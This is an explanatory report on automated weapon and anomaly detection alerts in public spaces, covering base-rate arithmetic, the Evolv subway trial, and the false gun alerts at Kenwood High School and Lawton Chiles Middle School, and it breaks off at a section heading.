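# When automated alerts send police: failures of anomaly and crowd detection in public spaces

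## How an alert becomes a police stop

Automated alert systems analyse data from cameras, microphones and walk-through scanners in public places. They send a message when the data resemble a gun, a gunshot, a dangerously dense crowd or a person acting strangely. Schools, transit agencies and police forces buy them because they have far more cameras than their staff can watch. By the vendors' own figures, Omnilert's gun-detection software is in more than 600 American schools, and Evolv's weapon scanners screen 850,000 people a day in school buildings. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports both figures and adds that there appears to be no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well such commercial products work, in schools or anywhere else.

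An alert is a message from a detector that something it is designed to flag may be present. Most alerts end when someone looks at the picture and closes the message. Some end with police stopping, searching, handcuffing or pointing guns at people, some of whom turn out to be unarmed.

### From sensor to officer

The usual path runs from a sensor to a score, a threshold, an alert, a reviewer, a dispatcher and an officer. The sensor is often an ordinary security camera that the school or station installed years earlier. Software labels the objects in each video frame as, for example, a dog, a human or a possible gun. It gives each possible gun a numerical score for how closely the object resembles the guns in the software's training images. The vendor or the customer sets a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert. The share of objects with a given score that are guns depends heavily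 on how many guns pass the camera, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such objects are guns.

A reviewer then confirms or cancels the alert before it reaches police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two rounds of review for Omnilert's product, in which the company's monitoring staff check whatever passes the threshold and school officials then decide whether the threat calls for police. Undark describes a shorter path, in which a remote operations centre validates the image and the alert goes to local police automatically. The whole process, including the human check, reportedly takes less than five seconds, which leaves the reviewer little time to question the image. IntelliSee, which also sells gun detection, offered buyers in Iowa round-the-clock human verification with a link to 911 call centres, and alerts that also go to administrators and to police officers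 stationed in schools.

Review removes many alerts before they reach police. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education examined the use of Omnilert in Baltimore County after a police stop there. According to Matthews, the office found that monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts sent on to the school district over two years warranted a message to police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, then out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four warranted a message to police. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, rather than software errors. But reviewers can also fail, for instance through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

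An alert can also reach police without the reviewer's approval if someone else who receives it calls them. In Baltimore County, the school district's safety office validates or cancels each alert and notifies police if it validates one. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

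The dispatcher takes the call, sends a patrol and describes the alert over the radio in a sentence or two. This description can leave out the uncertainty, so that "the software flagged an object that may be a gun" becomes "person with a gun". Researchers use the term "dispatch priming" for the influence of the dispatcher's words on an officer's later decisions.

Officers who arrive may look around and leave, or ask questions that a person can decline to answer. A coercive response is police action that the person is not free to refuse, such as a stop, a bag search, a pat-down, handcuffs, drawn guns or physical force. The alert can supply the legal ground for it. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at the nonprofit TechTonic Justice, described weapon detectors to Undark as "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines". US law generally requires reasonable suspicion for a stop and probable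 cause for an arrest.

Sometimes officers find no evidence to confirm or rule out an alert. The alert is then unconfirmed but not necessarily false, because someone may have fired a gun and driven off. Where records of stops and arrests go back into software that directs patrols, data from past police actions influences later ones, creating a feedback loop.

### Anomaly detectors and event detectors

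An anomaly detector flags whatever departs from a normal pattern that it has learned or been given. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built a deliberately simple one. It used an off-the-shelf image model to turn frames of uneventful video, some of it from a pedestrian walkway, into lists of numbers. It then scored each new frame by its distance from the five most similar normal frames. A bicycle on the walkway should score high simply because the normal footage contains none, even though the software was never told what a bicycle is.

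An event detector flags one defined thing, such as a visible gun or a crowd above a set density. Omnilert's software, for example, flags guns but not a fist fight in front of the same camera. The "augmented" cameras that French law allowed for the 2024 Olympics are also event detectors. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, lists eight events they may report, including a weapon, the start of a fire, a person on the ground after a fall and an overly dense crowd.

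Event detectors and anomaly detectors are both called "anomaly detection", partly because of the research literature. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) defines an anomaly as atypical appearance or motion, or as typical behaviour in the wrong setting. It also includes "supervised" systems, which developers train on labelled examples of predefined events and which are effectively event detectors. The OECD's database of AI incidents also puts events and anomalies under one label. Its entry *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives* (2024) lists Evolv's scanner under "Event/anomaly detection" as well as "Recognition/object detection".

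Vendors have practical reasons to sell a detector for a fixed list of events as "anomaly detection". A guard can act on an alert for "gun" or "fall" but can do very little with one for "unusual". What counts as normal also depends on the place. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues give the example of punching, which signals violence except in a boxing gym. Rashidi objects that "Rarity is not threat": the labels in the standard test footage mark things like a person running, which is seldom a matter for police. An event detector avoids that problem but misses everything that is not on its list.

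### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Four quantities determine how far to trust an alert. The base rate is how often the target occurs among everything the detector examines. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, and it is the most useful of the four to an officer on the way to a call.

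Precision follows from the other three. Suppose a detector examines N cases with base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. Then N × b of the cases are real, and the detector flags N × b × s of them. The remaining N × (1 − b) cases are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Divide the true alerts by all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In a hypothetical city, camera software judges 1,000,000 sightings a day, each of one person or object. A real gun appears once in 100 days, so the base rate is 1 in 100 million. The software flags 90 percent of real guns (its sensitivity) and 1 in 100,000 sightings without a gun (its false-positive rate). Over 100 days it raises about 1,000 false alerts, or ten a day, and on average 0.9 true ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.9 divided by 1,000.9, which is about 0.09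 percent, or roughly one alert in 1,100.

This detector is fairly good, since a gun is 90,000 times as likely to set it off as a harmless object is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) expresses the same rule as odds. The odds that an alert is true equal that ratio multiplied by the odds before the alert, which here is 90,000 times 1 in 100 million, or 0.0009. Concluding from the large ratio that the flagged person is probably armed is what forensic statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. For half of the alerts in the invented city to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111 million. The base rate matters just as much. If there were one gun a day instead of one every 100 days, and nothing else changed, precision would rise to about 8 percent.

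This arithmetic is older than camera software. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies it to software that labels people a high risk for violence, and cites the statisticians Altman and Bland for the medical version, in which a good test for a rare disease still produces many false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with giving the same warning in 2000 about software that flags unusual activity on computer networks. The vendor IntelliSee acknowledges the low base rate in its sales text, which describes the risk of a shooting as "extremely rare" and says that most schools will never have one.

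When a human reviewer cancels most of the false alerts, the alerts that reach police are more likely to be real. Someone still has to look at every alert, though, and people who receive many false alerts respond to the next one more slowly or less seriously, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Some operators stop using the system. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a weapon detector from CurvePoint, a Carnegie Mellon University spinout, but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, as TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports.

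### Moving the threshold

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but means missing more guns, and lowering it does the reverse. The table continues the invented example, with one real gun in 100 days. The middle row is the case above, and the other two rows are plausible guesses at the results of a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False alerts in 100 days | Chance of missing the gun | Precision |
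|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.09% |
| High | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 0.6% |

Even the high setting, which misses four guns in ten, produces well over a hundred false alerts for each true one.

In October 2022, a student at a school in Utica, New York, got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed a classmate. In a 2024 complaint over Evolv's advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that school officials responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, after which the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. That was double the earlier rate, according to Gizmodo's account of the filing.

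Anomaly detectors can produce many more false alarms. Rashidi set the threshold at the point where the software caught 90 percent of anomalous frames. On footage from the same scenes the software was trained on, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames at ten frames a second. A commercial product would merge neighbouring frames into one alert and use a better model, so this figure doesn't predict how any particular product would perform. But it shows that a respectable benchmark score guarantees little about the workload of the person at the screen.

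Gun-detection software cannot detect a gun that is out of view, whatever its alert threshold. In January 2025 a student fatally shot a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's software was running there. The company told Undark that he had not brandished the weapon in front of any camera running the software. Sensitivity measured on images of visible guns therefore overstates the share of guns in a building that the system will detect.

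### The Evolv trial in the New York subway

New York City police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in summer 2024. Riders walk through the scanner, which uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields and software to assess objects by material, size and shape. The police published the results that October in a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* and City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024) report the same figures from it: 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry.

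The reported false-positive rate of 4.29 percent is the 118 false alerts divided by all scans. An article on the site of Roosevelt House, the public policy institute of Hunter College, gives "a false positive rate of 90%", which is the share of alerts that were false, 118 out of 130. Precision was therefore about 9 percent if every knife counts as a true alert, and zero if only guns count.

The scanners' false-positive rate was more than 4,000 times that of the hypothetical cameras, but their precision was about 100 times higher because their targets were far more common. About one scan in 230 found a knife, compared with one sighting in 100 million that showed a gun.

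The share of weapons the scanners caught is unknown, because the police statement does not count weapons that passed without an alert. Without that count, the trial cannot show that no guns got through, though Sommerfeldt's *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* reports that Stoic Point Capital Management, a hedge fund that invested early in Evolv, praised it on that ground. The absence of guns doesn't prove much against the scanners either, since riders could refuse the scan and enter by another turnstile. Donald Maye of IPVM, which tests surveillance products, told Sommerfeldt that 118 false alerts was a low number given all the metal objects people carry, and that police may have kept the sensitivity low, at the risk of missing some weapons. Evolv's chief executive had told investors that March that subways were not a good use of the product. The trial averaged about 91 scans a day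 in a system with more than 3 million daily riders. Scanning all of them at the same error rate would have produced nearly 129,000 false alerts a day.

### Where the path breaks

Cases from schools, streets and stations show five kinds of failure. First, the target can be so rare that most alerts are false, even with a good detector. Second, conditions can differ from those the detector was built for. This distribution shift reduced the accuracy of Rashidi's detector to about chance on unfamiliar scenes. Third, someone can manipulate the system. Ray and Boitey (2026) report in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* that a student hacked a listening device at his school and created fake gunshot alerts. Fourth, a reviewer can confirm an alert that the image does not support. Fifth, people can miscommunicate, as when a principal reports an alert to police after the safety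 office has cancelled it.

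## A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, and what officers are told on the way

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police responded to a gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. Two school safety officials and a police department representative looked at the picture, decided it showed no gun, and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The first officer arrived 17 minutes later, and police pointed guns at a 16-year-old who had been eating chips.

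### Nineteen minutes on 20 October 2025

Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends that Monday evening, waiting for a ride home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert's software flagged the bag of Doritos he was holding as a possible gun. The company's monitoring staff checked the image and agreed. Blake Mitchell, an Omnilert spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held". Within seconds, the staff forwarded the image to the school district's safety team, along with a short video and the camera's location.

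The safety team disagreed with them. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and the police department's Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the response.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. According to the Baltimore County Public Schools timeline, the patrol officer was responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon".

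Allen said he had finished the chips and pocketed the empty bag by the time police arrived. Several officers aimed guns at him and shouted at him to get down. He raised his hands and did as they said. They handcuffed him, made him lean over the hood of a patrol car while they searched him, and then had him sit on the curb. They found only the Doritos bag.

In a lawsuit filed a year later, the four students describe a larger operation. They allege that at least six police cruisers and eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and that officers ordered all four students onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks, according to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The first news reports had described only Allen in handcuffs. One officer allegedly explained the search by saying "It's the Omnilert", and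 another thanked the students for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem". If that remark is accurate, the officer thought running could have made the stop far more dangerous.

The warning also lost detail on its way to the patrol car. At 7:04 it consisted of a picture, a video and a location. The students allege that it also gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present. By 7:23 it was a report of a person with a weapon, which left out that software had raised the alarm and that three reviewers had rejected it. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to police. Allen says that officers showed him the image, which he said "looked like a bag of chips."

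### Who received the alert and who could act on it

Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Only the district's safety office could validate or cancel it, and the others received it for information. But they all saw a picture of a student apparently holding a gun, and the software did not prevent the others from calling the police about it.

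The cancellation went out as a second text message. It did not withdraw the first one or block the link to the video, so anyone who opened the original alert afterwards could still watch the footage that had set it off. A correction sent this way works only if everyone who received the alert reads the correction before acting.

The phone display made the cancellation easier to miss. The principal opened the text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", the inspector general's office wrote, as quoted by The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after she watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoke with police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds.

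The students' lawyers allege that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation, opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the screenshot on without checking whether the alert was still active. In both versions she acted on an out-of-date message, and they differ mainly on how hard she tried to check it.

Others could also have checked after her. The district's timeline doesn't show the school resource officer or the precinct asking the safety office about the alert's status. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and the department's own facilitator had helped to cancel it, so the department had the correct information at 7:06. According to the students, the officers sent to the school at 7:23 had not seen the cancellation.

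The rule for principals was also unclear. Gboyinde Onijala, the district's spokesperson, first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer. That Thursday she clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central office security staff. The district took several days to state its own rule correctly, so a principal who got an alert about an apparent gun on her phone after hours could easily have got it wrong.

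Her experience with the system may not have helped her much either. Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023. If there were 5,000, spread evenly over 165 schools, each school would have had about 30 in two years, or a little more than one a month. The safety office, which sees every alert, would quickly learn that hardly any require police. A principal who sees mainly her own school's alerts would have far less to go on, and good reason to fear ignoring a real one.

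Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year but sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety and security, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. His team reviews each alert before involving police, and usually sends the principal a picture of the student to ask who it is. When the object is a toy weapon, the team calls the parents. Stoddard said his district had had no false positives, but that is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record because he seems not to count toy guns as errors and, as Onijala pointed out, Charles County has far fewer students. One argument for telling principals early is that the people in the building have to lock the doors in a real shooting. Still, Charles County's arrangement would have removed the step that failed at Kenwood.

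### What the inspector general found

The Office of the Inspector General for Education opened its investigation after several people complained that the school system's detection software was ineffective and that its algorithm singled out disadvantaged students and students of color. The office sent its findings to the county's superintendent in November 2025.

The investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. They disputed the popular account that the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, writing that it had not picked out the "blue potato chip bag" itself as a threat. Allen was holding an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the item's reflective surface contributed. Omnilert gave the bag a larger role, attributing the alert to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen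 held it. Mitchell said most people would think it looks like a gun even if they know it is not one, though the company's privacy policy prevented him from sharing the image.

The distinction matters more for future alerts than for the students involved. If the bag alone had caused the error, the developers could train the software on more pictures of chip bags. A hand holding a small, shiny object at hip level is a much broader category. It presumably includes many ways of holding a phone, which students do in front of school cameras all day.

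The students' lawyers cite the same investigation to claim that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. The inspector general found only that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts sent to the district required a call to police. An alert about a replica gun may be a correct detection and still need no police response. But the inspector general's figure is more useful for deciding whether to send armed officers.

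Investigators were told that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district produced no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alert system and had given no individual training, though staff could take an internal course online. They also found weaknesses in the school procedures that allowed someone to pass a cancelled alert to police as a possible active threat.

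Their recommendations address these failures. The safety office should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should open alerts in the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the same format, instead of relying on text messages. Executive staff and the police department should be trained on the alert protocols twice a year. These steps make a cancellation easier to see, but each recipient still has to look for it, and the steps would not by themselves show it to a dispatcher.

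The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that the report "affirms the information" from its own internal review. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners that November, and reminded school resource officers of the procedure for after-hours alerts. In an October statement issued jointly with the police department and County Councilman Julian Jones, the district had promised to add reminders about Omnilert to an annual safety training. Jones said the district and police had also shown him examples of Omnilert capturing information that helped prevent bad outcomes. The statement does not describe any of these examples, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the harm from false alerts.

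Omnilert and the district both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. They were right in a narrow sense, since Omnilert promises to detect possible guns and pass them to people for a decision. But the company also sells a human check between detection and that decision, and its reviewers approved the picture. Baltimore County pays $560,000 a year for this check. The district's whole contract with Omnilert is worth $2.6 million over three years and runs until 2027, according to The Banner.

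The number of cameras in the system is uncertain. The district and The Banner's first report put it at about 7,000, while The Banner's later article gives 9,500 and attributes the figure to the inspector general. The district may have added cameras since 2024, or the district and the inspector general may count them differently. For a given number of alerts, the higher figure makes the alert rate per camera about a quarter lower.

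### The dispute over bias

The inspector general's office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" when it flagged Allen, who is Black. According to the Banner, the office reasoned that the software analyzes only a moving object, not a person's gender or race.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected the conclusion the day after the report came out. He said he was sceptical of using the technology on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and doubted that the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

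The inspector general's reasoning does not fully answer his first objection, which is about the software. A detector can make more errors with dark-skinned people without receiving race as an input. This could happen if, for example, its training images contained too few dark-skinned hands holding harmless things, or if poor light reduced the contrast between the hand and the object. To find out, investigators would have to compare how often the software flags unarmed students with darker and lighter skin under similar conditions. They could start with the district's archive of thousands of alerts, but they would also need to estimate how many students in each group passed the cameras.

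Davis's second objection concerns a person's judgement, and neither an examination of the software nor a single incident can settle it. The principal's calls about earlier alerts might have given some indication if the district had recorded them along with the students' race.

### A second alert, and the lawsuit

On Friday 7 November 2025, eighteen days after the Kenwood stop, Omnilert raised an alert at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. The AI Incident Database entry *Parkville High School* gives the date. Staff moved students elsewhere while officers searched the school, found no weapon, and normal activities resumed, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The district had held a safety update meeting for staff two days before the alert. If the safety office validated this alert, the district followed its procedure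 and police still searched a school with no gun in it. Better handling of cancellations would not prevent such a case, because there is no cancellation to handle. But no one reported officers pointing guns at students at Parkville, so the response there was considerably less severe than at Kenwood.

The four Kenwood students, all of whom are Black, sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit legal organisation, represents them together with two law firms. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures for false alerts and that Omnilert was negligent. No court has ruled on these claims.

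The students' lawyers put the software's error at the start of "a chain of human failures" (Lawyers' Committee, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). They also allege that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts and deployed it with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", a phrase from the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). That last allegation looks too strong, since the district did have a protocol, and the safety office followed it at 7:06. The inspector general's findings support a weaker version, that the district could not show it had trained people in the protocol.

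The students seek compensatory and punitive damages. They also want an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or a comparable system, until they adopt adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They say the system is still running at Kenwood. Omnilert said it was reviewing the suit and was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. A county spokesperson declined to comment on pending litigation.

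The claim against the officers is legally awkward because they did not know what their department knew. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin, provided that whoever issued it had reasonable suspicion. If the issuer did not, the stop violates the Fourth Amendment, although officers who relied on the bulletin in good faith may have a defence in a civil suit. An alert that a police representative has already cancelled seems a weak basis for suspicion. The defendants can answer that the precinct relied on the principal's report, a separate message from a responsible adult. But she had seen only the picture that the safety office rejected, so the court may have to decide how far her report counts as independent.

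Omnilert is also being sued over a gun its software missed. In May 2026, a student injured in the Antioch High School shooting in Nashville sued both Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the school's system. The student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit what the software can detect. If a vendor lowers its alert threshold to miss fewer guns, it will also send its reviewers more false alarms like the one involving Allen.

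### How a dispatcher's words change what officers do

Baltimore County Police defended the stop, saying officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". By that account, the information was a large part of why the stop happened, whether or not the stop was proportionate. Researchers have tested how such information influences officers in experiments on dispatch priming.

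Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver and a former police officer, published the most direct test, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, in 2020. He recruited 306 serving officers and used a firearms training simulator, which plays a filmed scene on a large screen and lets the officer respond by firing a weapon without live rounds. He randomly assigned what each officer heard from the dispatcher beforehand. Some heard that the man they were going to meet appeared to be holding a gun, others heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a third group heard nothing about an object.

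When the man on the screen pulled out a phone, the share of officers who shot him was 62 percent among those who had heard about a gun, 28 percent among those who had heard nothing about an object, and 6 percent among those who had heard about a phone. The officers faced the same kind of scene and got their messages at random, so the message is the best explanation for the differences.

The 28 percent error rate shows that the scene was difficult even without a misleading message, because a fast movement with a dark object leaves an officer little time. The false report of a gun more than doubled the errors. The accurate report of a phone prevented most of them, and this result bears most directly on Kenwood, where someone at the police department knew that there was no gun. Taylor's experiment suggests that passing on such a fact changes what officers do when they face the person, as well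 as sparing them a wasted trip.

A dispatcher's report of a gun is evidence, and an officer who ignored it would react more slowly when it was true. But officers cannot weigh a report properly without knowing where it came from. The odds form of the precision rule shows how much the source matters. Suppose an officer glimpses an object whose appearance is twice as likely if it is a gun as if it is something harmless. If the officer believes the report has a 90 percent chance of being true, the odds of a gun are 9 to 1 before the glimpse and 18 to 1 after it, or about 95 percent. If the officer knows the report comes from a kind of software alert that warrants police less than once in 100 cases, the odds are at most 1 to 99 before the same glimpse and 2 to 99 after it, or about 2 percent.

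These numbers are invented except for the one in 100, which applies to all the alerts that reached the district. An alert deserves much more trust if the safety office has validated it, and less if the office has cancelled it. But a patrol officer who hears "suspicious person with a weapon" cannot tell whether the alert was validated or cancelled, or even that software was involved. The phrase sounds like a report from a witness who saw a gun.

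David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and Timothy Pleskac (2018) studied prior information with a simpler task in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*. Police officers and people with no police training looked at pictures of armed and unarmed men on a computer and quickly decided whether to shoot, with or without information from a dispatcher beforehand. In earlier experiments of this type, untrained people had, under some conditions, shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Prior information reduced that bias, and the police officers showed less of it than the untrained participants.

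To study how the information affects the decision, the three researchers used a model in which a person gathers evidence over a fraction of a second until it reaches one of two limits, "shoot" or "don't shoot". "Shoot" can become more likely because the person starts closer to that limit, reads the object as more gun-like, or needs less evidence to decide. In a companion paper, *How Race Affects Evidence Accumulation During the Decision to Shoot* (2018), they found that a target's race mainly affected how participants read the object.

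If a false report mainly moves the starting point of an officer's judgment, the officer can correct for it with a few more seconds and a clear view, because evidence from the object keeps coming in. Distance and cover would then help a great deal. If the report changes how the officer reads the object, more time would help less, and the correction would have to come before the officer arrives.

### From the simulator to a real stop

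Taylor's experiment supports the claim that the message officers receive affects how often they shoot, because the scene itself stayed the same. His percentages are a much weaker guide to how often officers shoot on the street. He built the scene to be ambiguous, and officers in a firearms simulator expect that they may have to shoot. No one gets hurt or faces an inquiry afterwards. The officer also has few of the choices available in a real call, such as waiting behind a car, shouting from a distance or asking the dispatcher where the report came from. American police fatally shoot about a thousand people a year, against tens of millions of encounters with the public, so most real calls do not end in a shooting.

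The students at Kenwood faced drawn guns, handcuffs and a search, but no officer fired. The experiment did not measure any of those three tactics. Judging by the police statement, the report of a weapon probably led to them too, but a test would have to record when officers draw a gun, how close they go and whether they handcuff someone. It is also unclear whether officers who arrive together, as several did at Kenwood, restrain one another or spread the alarm, and a simulator with one officer cannot answer that.

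Caveats can also be lost outside the laboratory, though real cases cannot show what would have happened if they had been passed on. In Cleveland in November 2014, a 911 caller reported someone with a gun in a park, but said that it was "probably fake" and that the person was probably a juvenile. The dispatcher did not pass on either remark. An officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had a replica gun, within seconds of arriving. The uncertainty in that case came from a human witness, but every software alert also carries some uncertainty, and dispatchers could routinely tell officers about it.

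The Lawyers' Committee proposes something similar. It wants the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers to hear when a call came from an AI alert. At Kenwood, an automatic log would have shown the 7:06 cancellation to whoever took the precinct's call eleven minutes later, if the call-taker had linked the two reports. The third proposal is less certain to help. Taylor's officers heard that there was a gun, that there was a phone, or nothing about an object, but none heard that a camera system had flagged a possible gun that no one had confirmed. Some officers might slow down on hearing that, while others might focus on the word "gun" and respond much as they did to the first message.

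## A clarinet taken for a rifle: how human reviewers fail

At Kenwood, the vendor's staff agreed with the software, but the school district's reviewers overruled both. Seven weeks later, at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, nobody questioned the alert until an officer was searching classrooms.

### The alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025, police in Oviedo received an alert about a man in camouflage inside Lawton Chiles Middle School with a suspected weapon "being held in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The alert came from ZeroEyes, which, like Omnilert, sells gun-detection software with human review. ZeroEyes' reviewers, who have military or police experience, looked at the picture and passed it on.

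The school locked down. An officer searched classrooms without finding the man or hearing any commotion. Then dispatchers told him that a closer look at the footage showed the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet.

The boy had dressed as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One* for a themed dress-up day, in camouflage and a tactical vest, according to the police record cited in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. He told the officer he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet. Police took no further action.

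Unlike at Kenwood, the correction reached the officer in time to change his response, and he began looking for a musician instead of a gunman. But the footage was reviewed again only after the lockdown and search had begun, and neither account includes a reason why this could not have happened a few minutes earlier.

The costume probably made the remote reviewers' job harder. Camouflage and a tactical vest make a long dark object look much more like a rifle to someone who knows nothing about the school. Anyone in the building would have known it was dress-up day. The ZeroEyes staff were experts on guns, but judging the image correctly also took some knowledge of the school calendar.

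The district's superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the safety system had worked as intended. The principal's letter to families mentioned the instrument but not the costume, and asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". Ciullo thought leaving out the costume was unfair to ZeroEyes, because families were joking about a tuba setting off the next lockdown without knowing what the reviewers had seen. The letter was also hard on the boy, who said he was not pretending anything.

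### Is it better to send police than not?

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error. He told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police officials want the alert even when there is only "a fraction of a doubt". This is an argument about costs, and a simple rule can test it. Let p be the probability that the gun is real, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false response. Sending police has the lower expected cost when

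p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false response, police should go whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. The rule partly supports Alaimo, because it makes sense to act on alerts that are probably false when a miss is much worse than a false response.

M is only the harm that a police response would have prevented, which is less than the whole harm of a school shooting. Suppose a shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a false armed response, one visible gun in ten leads to a shooting, and police arrive in time to prevent one shooting in ten. M is then 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 times F. Chad Marlow, who studies school security for the American Civil Liberties Union, thinks the chance of arriving in time is close to zero, because most attackers keep their gun hidden until moments before firing. If he is right, M is much smaller and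 police should respond to far fewer alerts.

F varies too. At Oviedo, the false alarm led to a lockdown, frightened a band class and took up an officer's time. At Kenwood, it led to drawn guns, handcuffs and a search. A false alarm also carries a small chance that officers will shoot someone.

### What a second look adds

The other quantity in the rule, p, depends on how well the reviewers do their job. In the invented city from earlier, camera software produces 1,000 false alerts and on average 0.9 true ones in 100 days, so a raw alert has about a 0.09 percent chance of being true. If a reviewer passes 90 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, police receive 0.81 true alerts and 10 false ones over the same 100 days. Precision rises to 0.81 / 10.81, or about 7.5 percent.

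This reviewer is worth having, since police now get one false alert every ten days instead of ten a day. But the system also misses a few more guns. The software alone misses 10 percent, and the reviewer rejects a tenth of those it detects, so together they miss 19 percent.

The 1 percent figure assumes that the reviewer is good at judging the images the software got wrong. The reviewer sees only images the software flagged, so the false alerts show umbrellas at odd angles, blurred phones and the occasional clarinet, not students with empty hands. If the blur that caused the software's error also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer might pass 5 percent of the false alerts. Police would then receive 50 false alerts along with the 0.81 true ones, a precision of about 1.6 percent.

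The real figure could well be closer to 5 percent than to 1. In Baltimore County, about 4 percent of flagged objects got past Omnilert's monitoring, though some were replica guns, which a reviewer might reasonably pass.

A second reviewer looking at the same blurred still would add little. Reviewers would learn more from information the software did not have, such as the next few seconds of video, a view from another camera, or a call to someone at the school. Charles County's security team gets such information by asking principals to identify the student in the picture. A similar question at Lawton Chiles might well have revealed that half the school was in costume.

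### Adding a milder response

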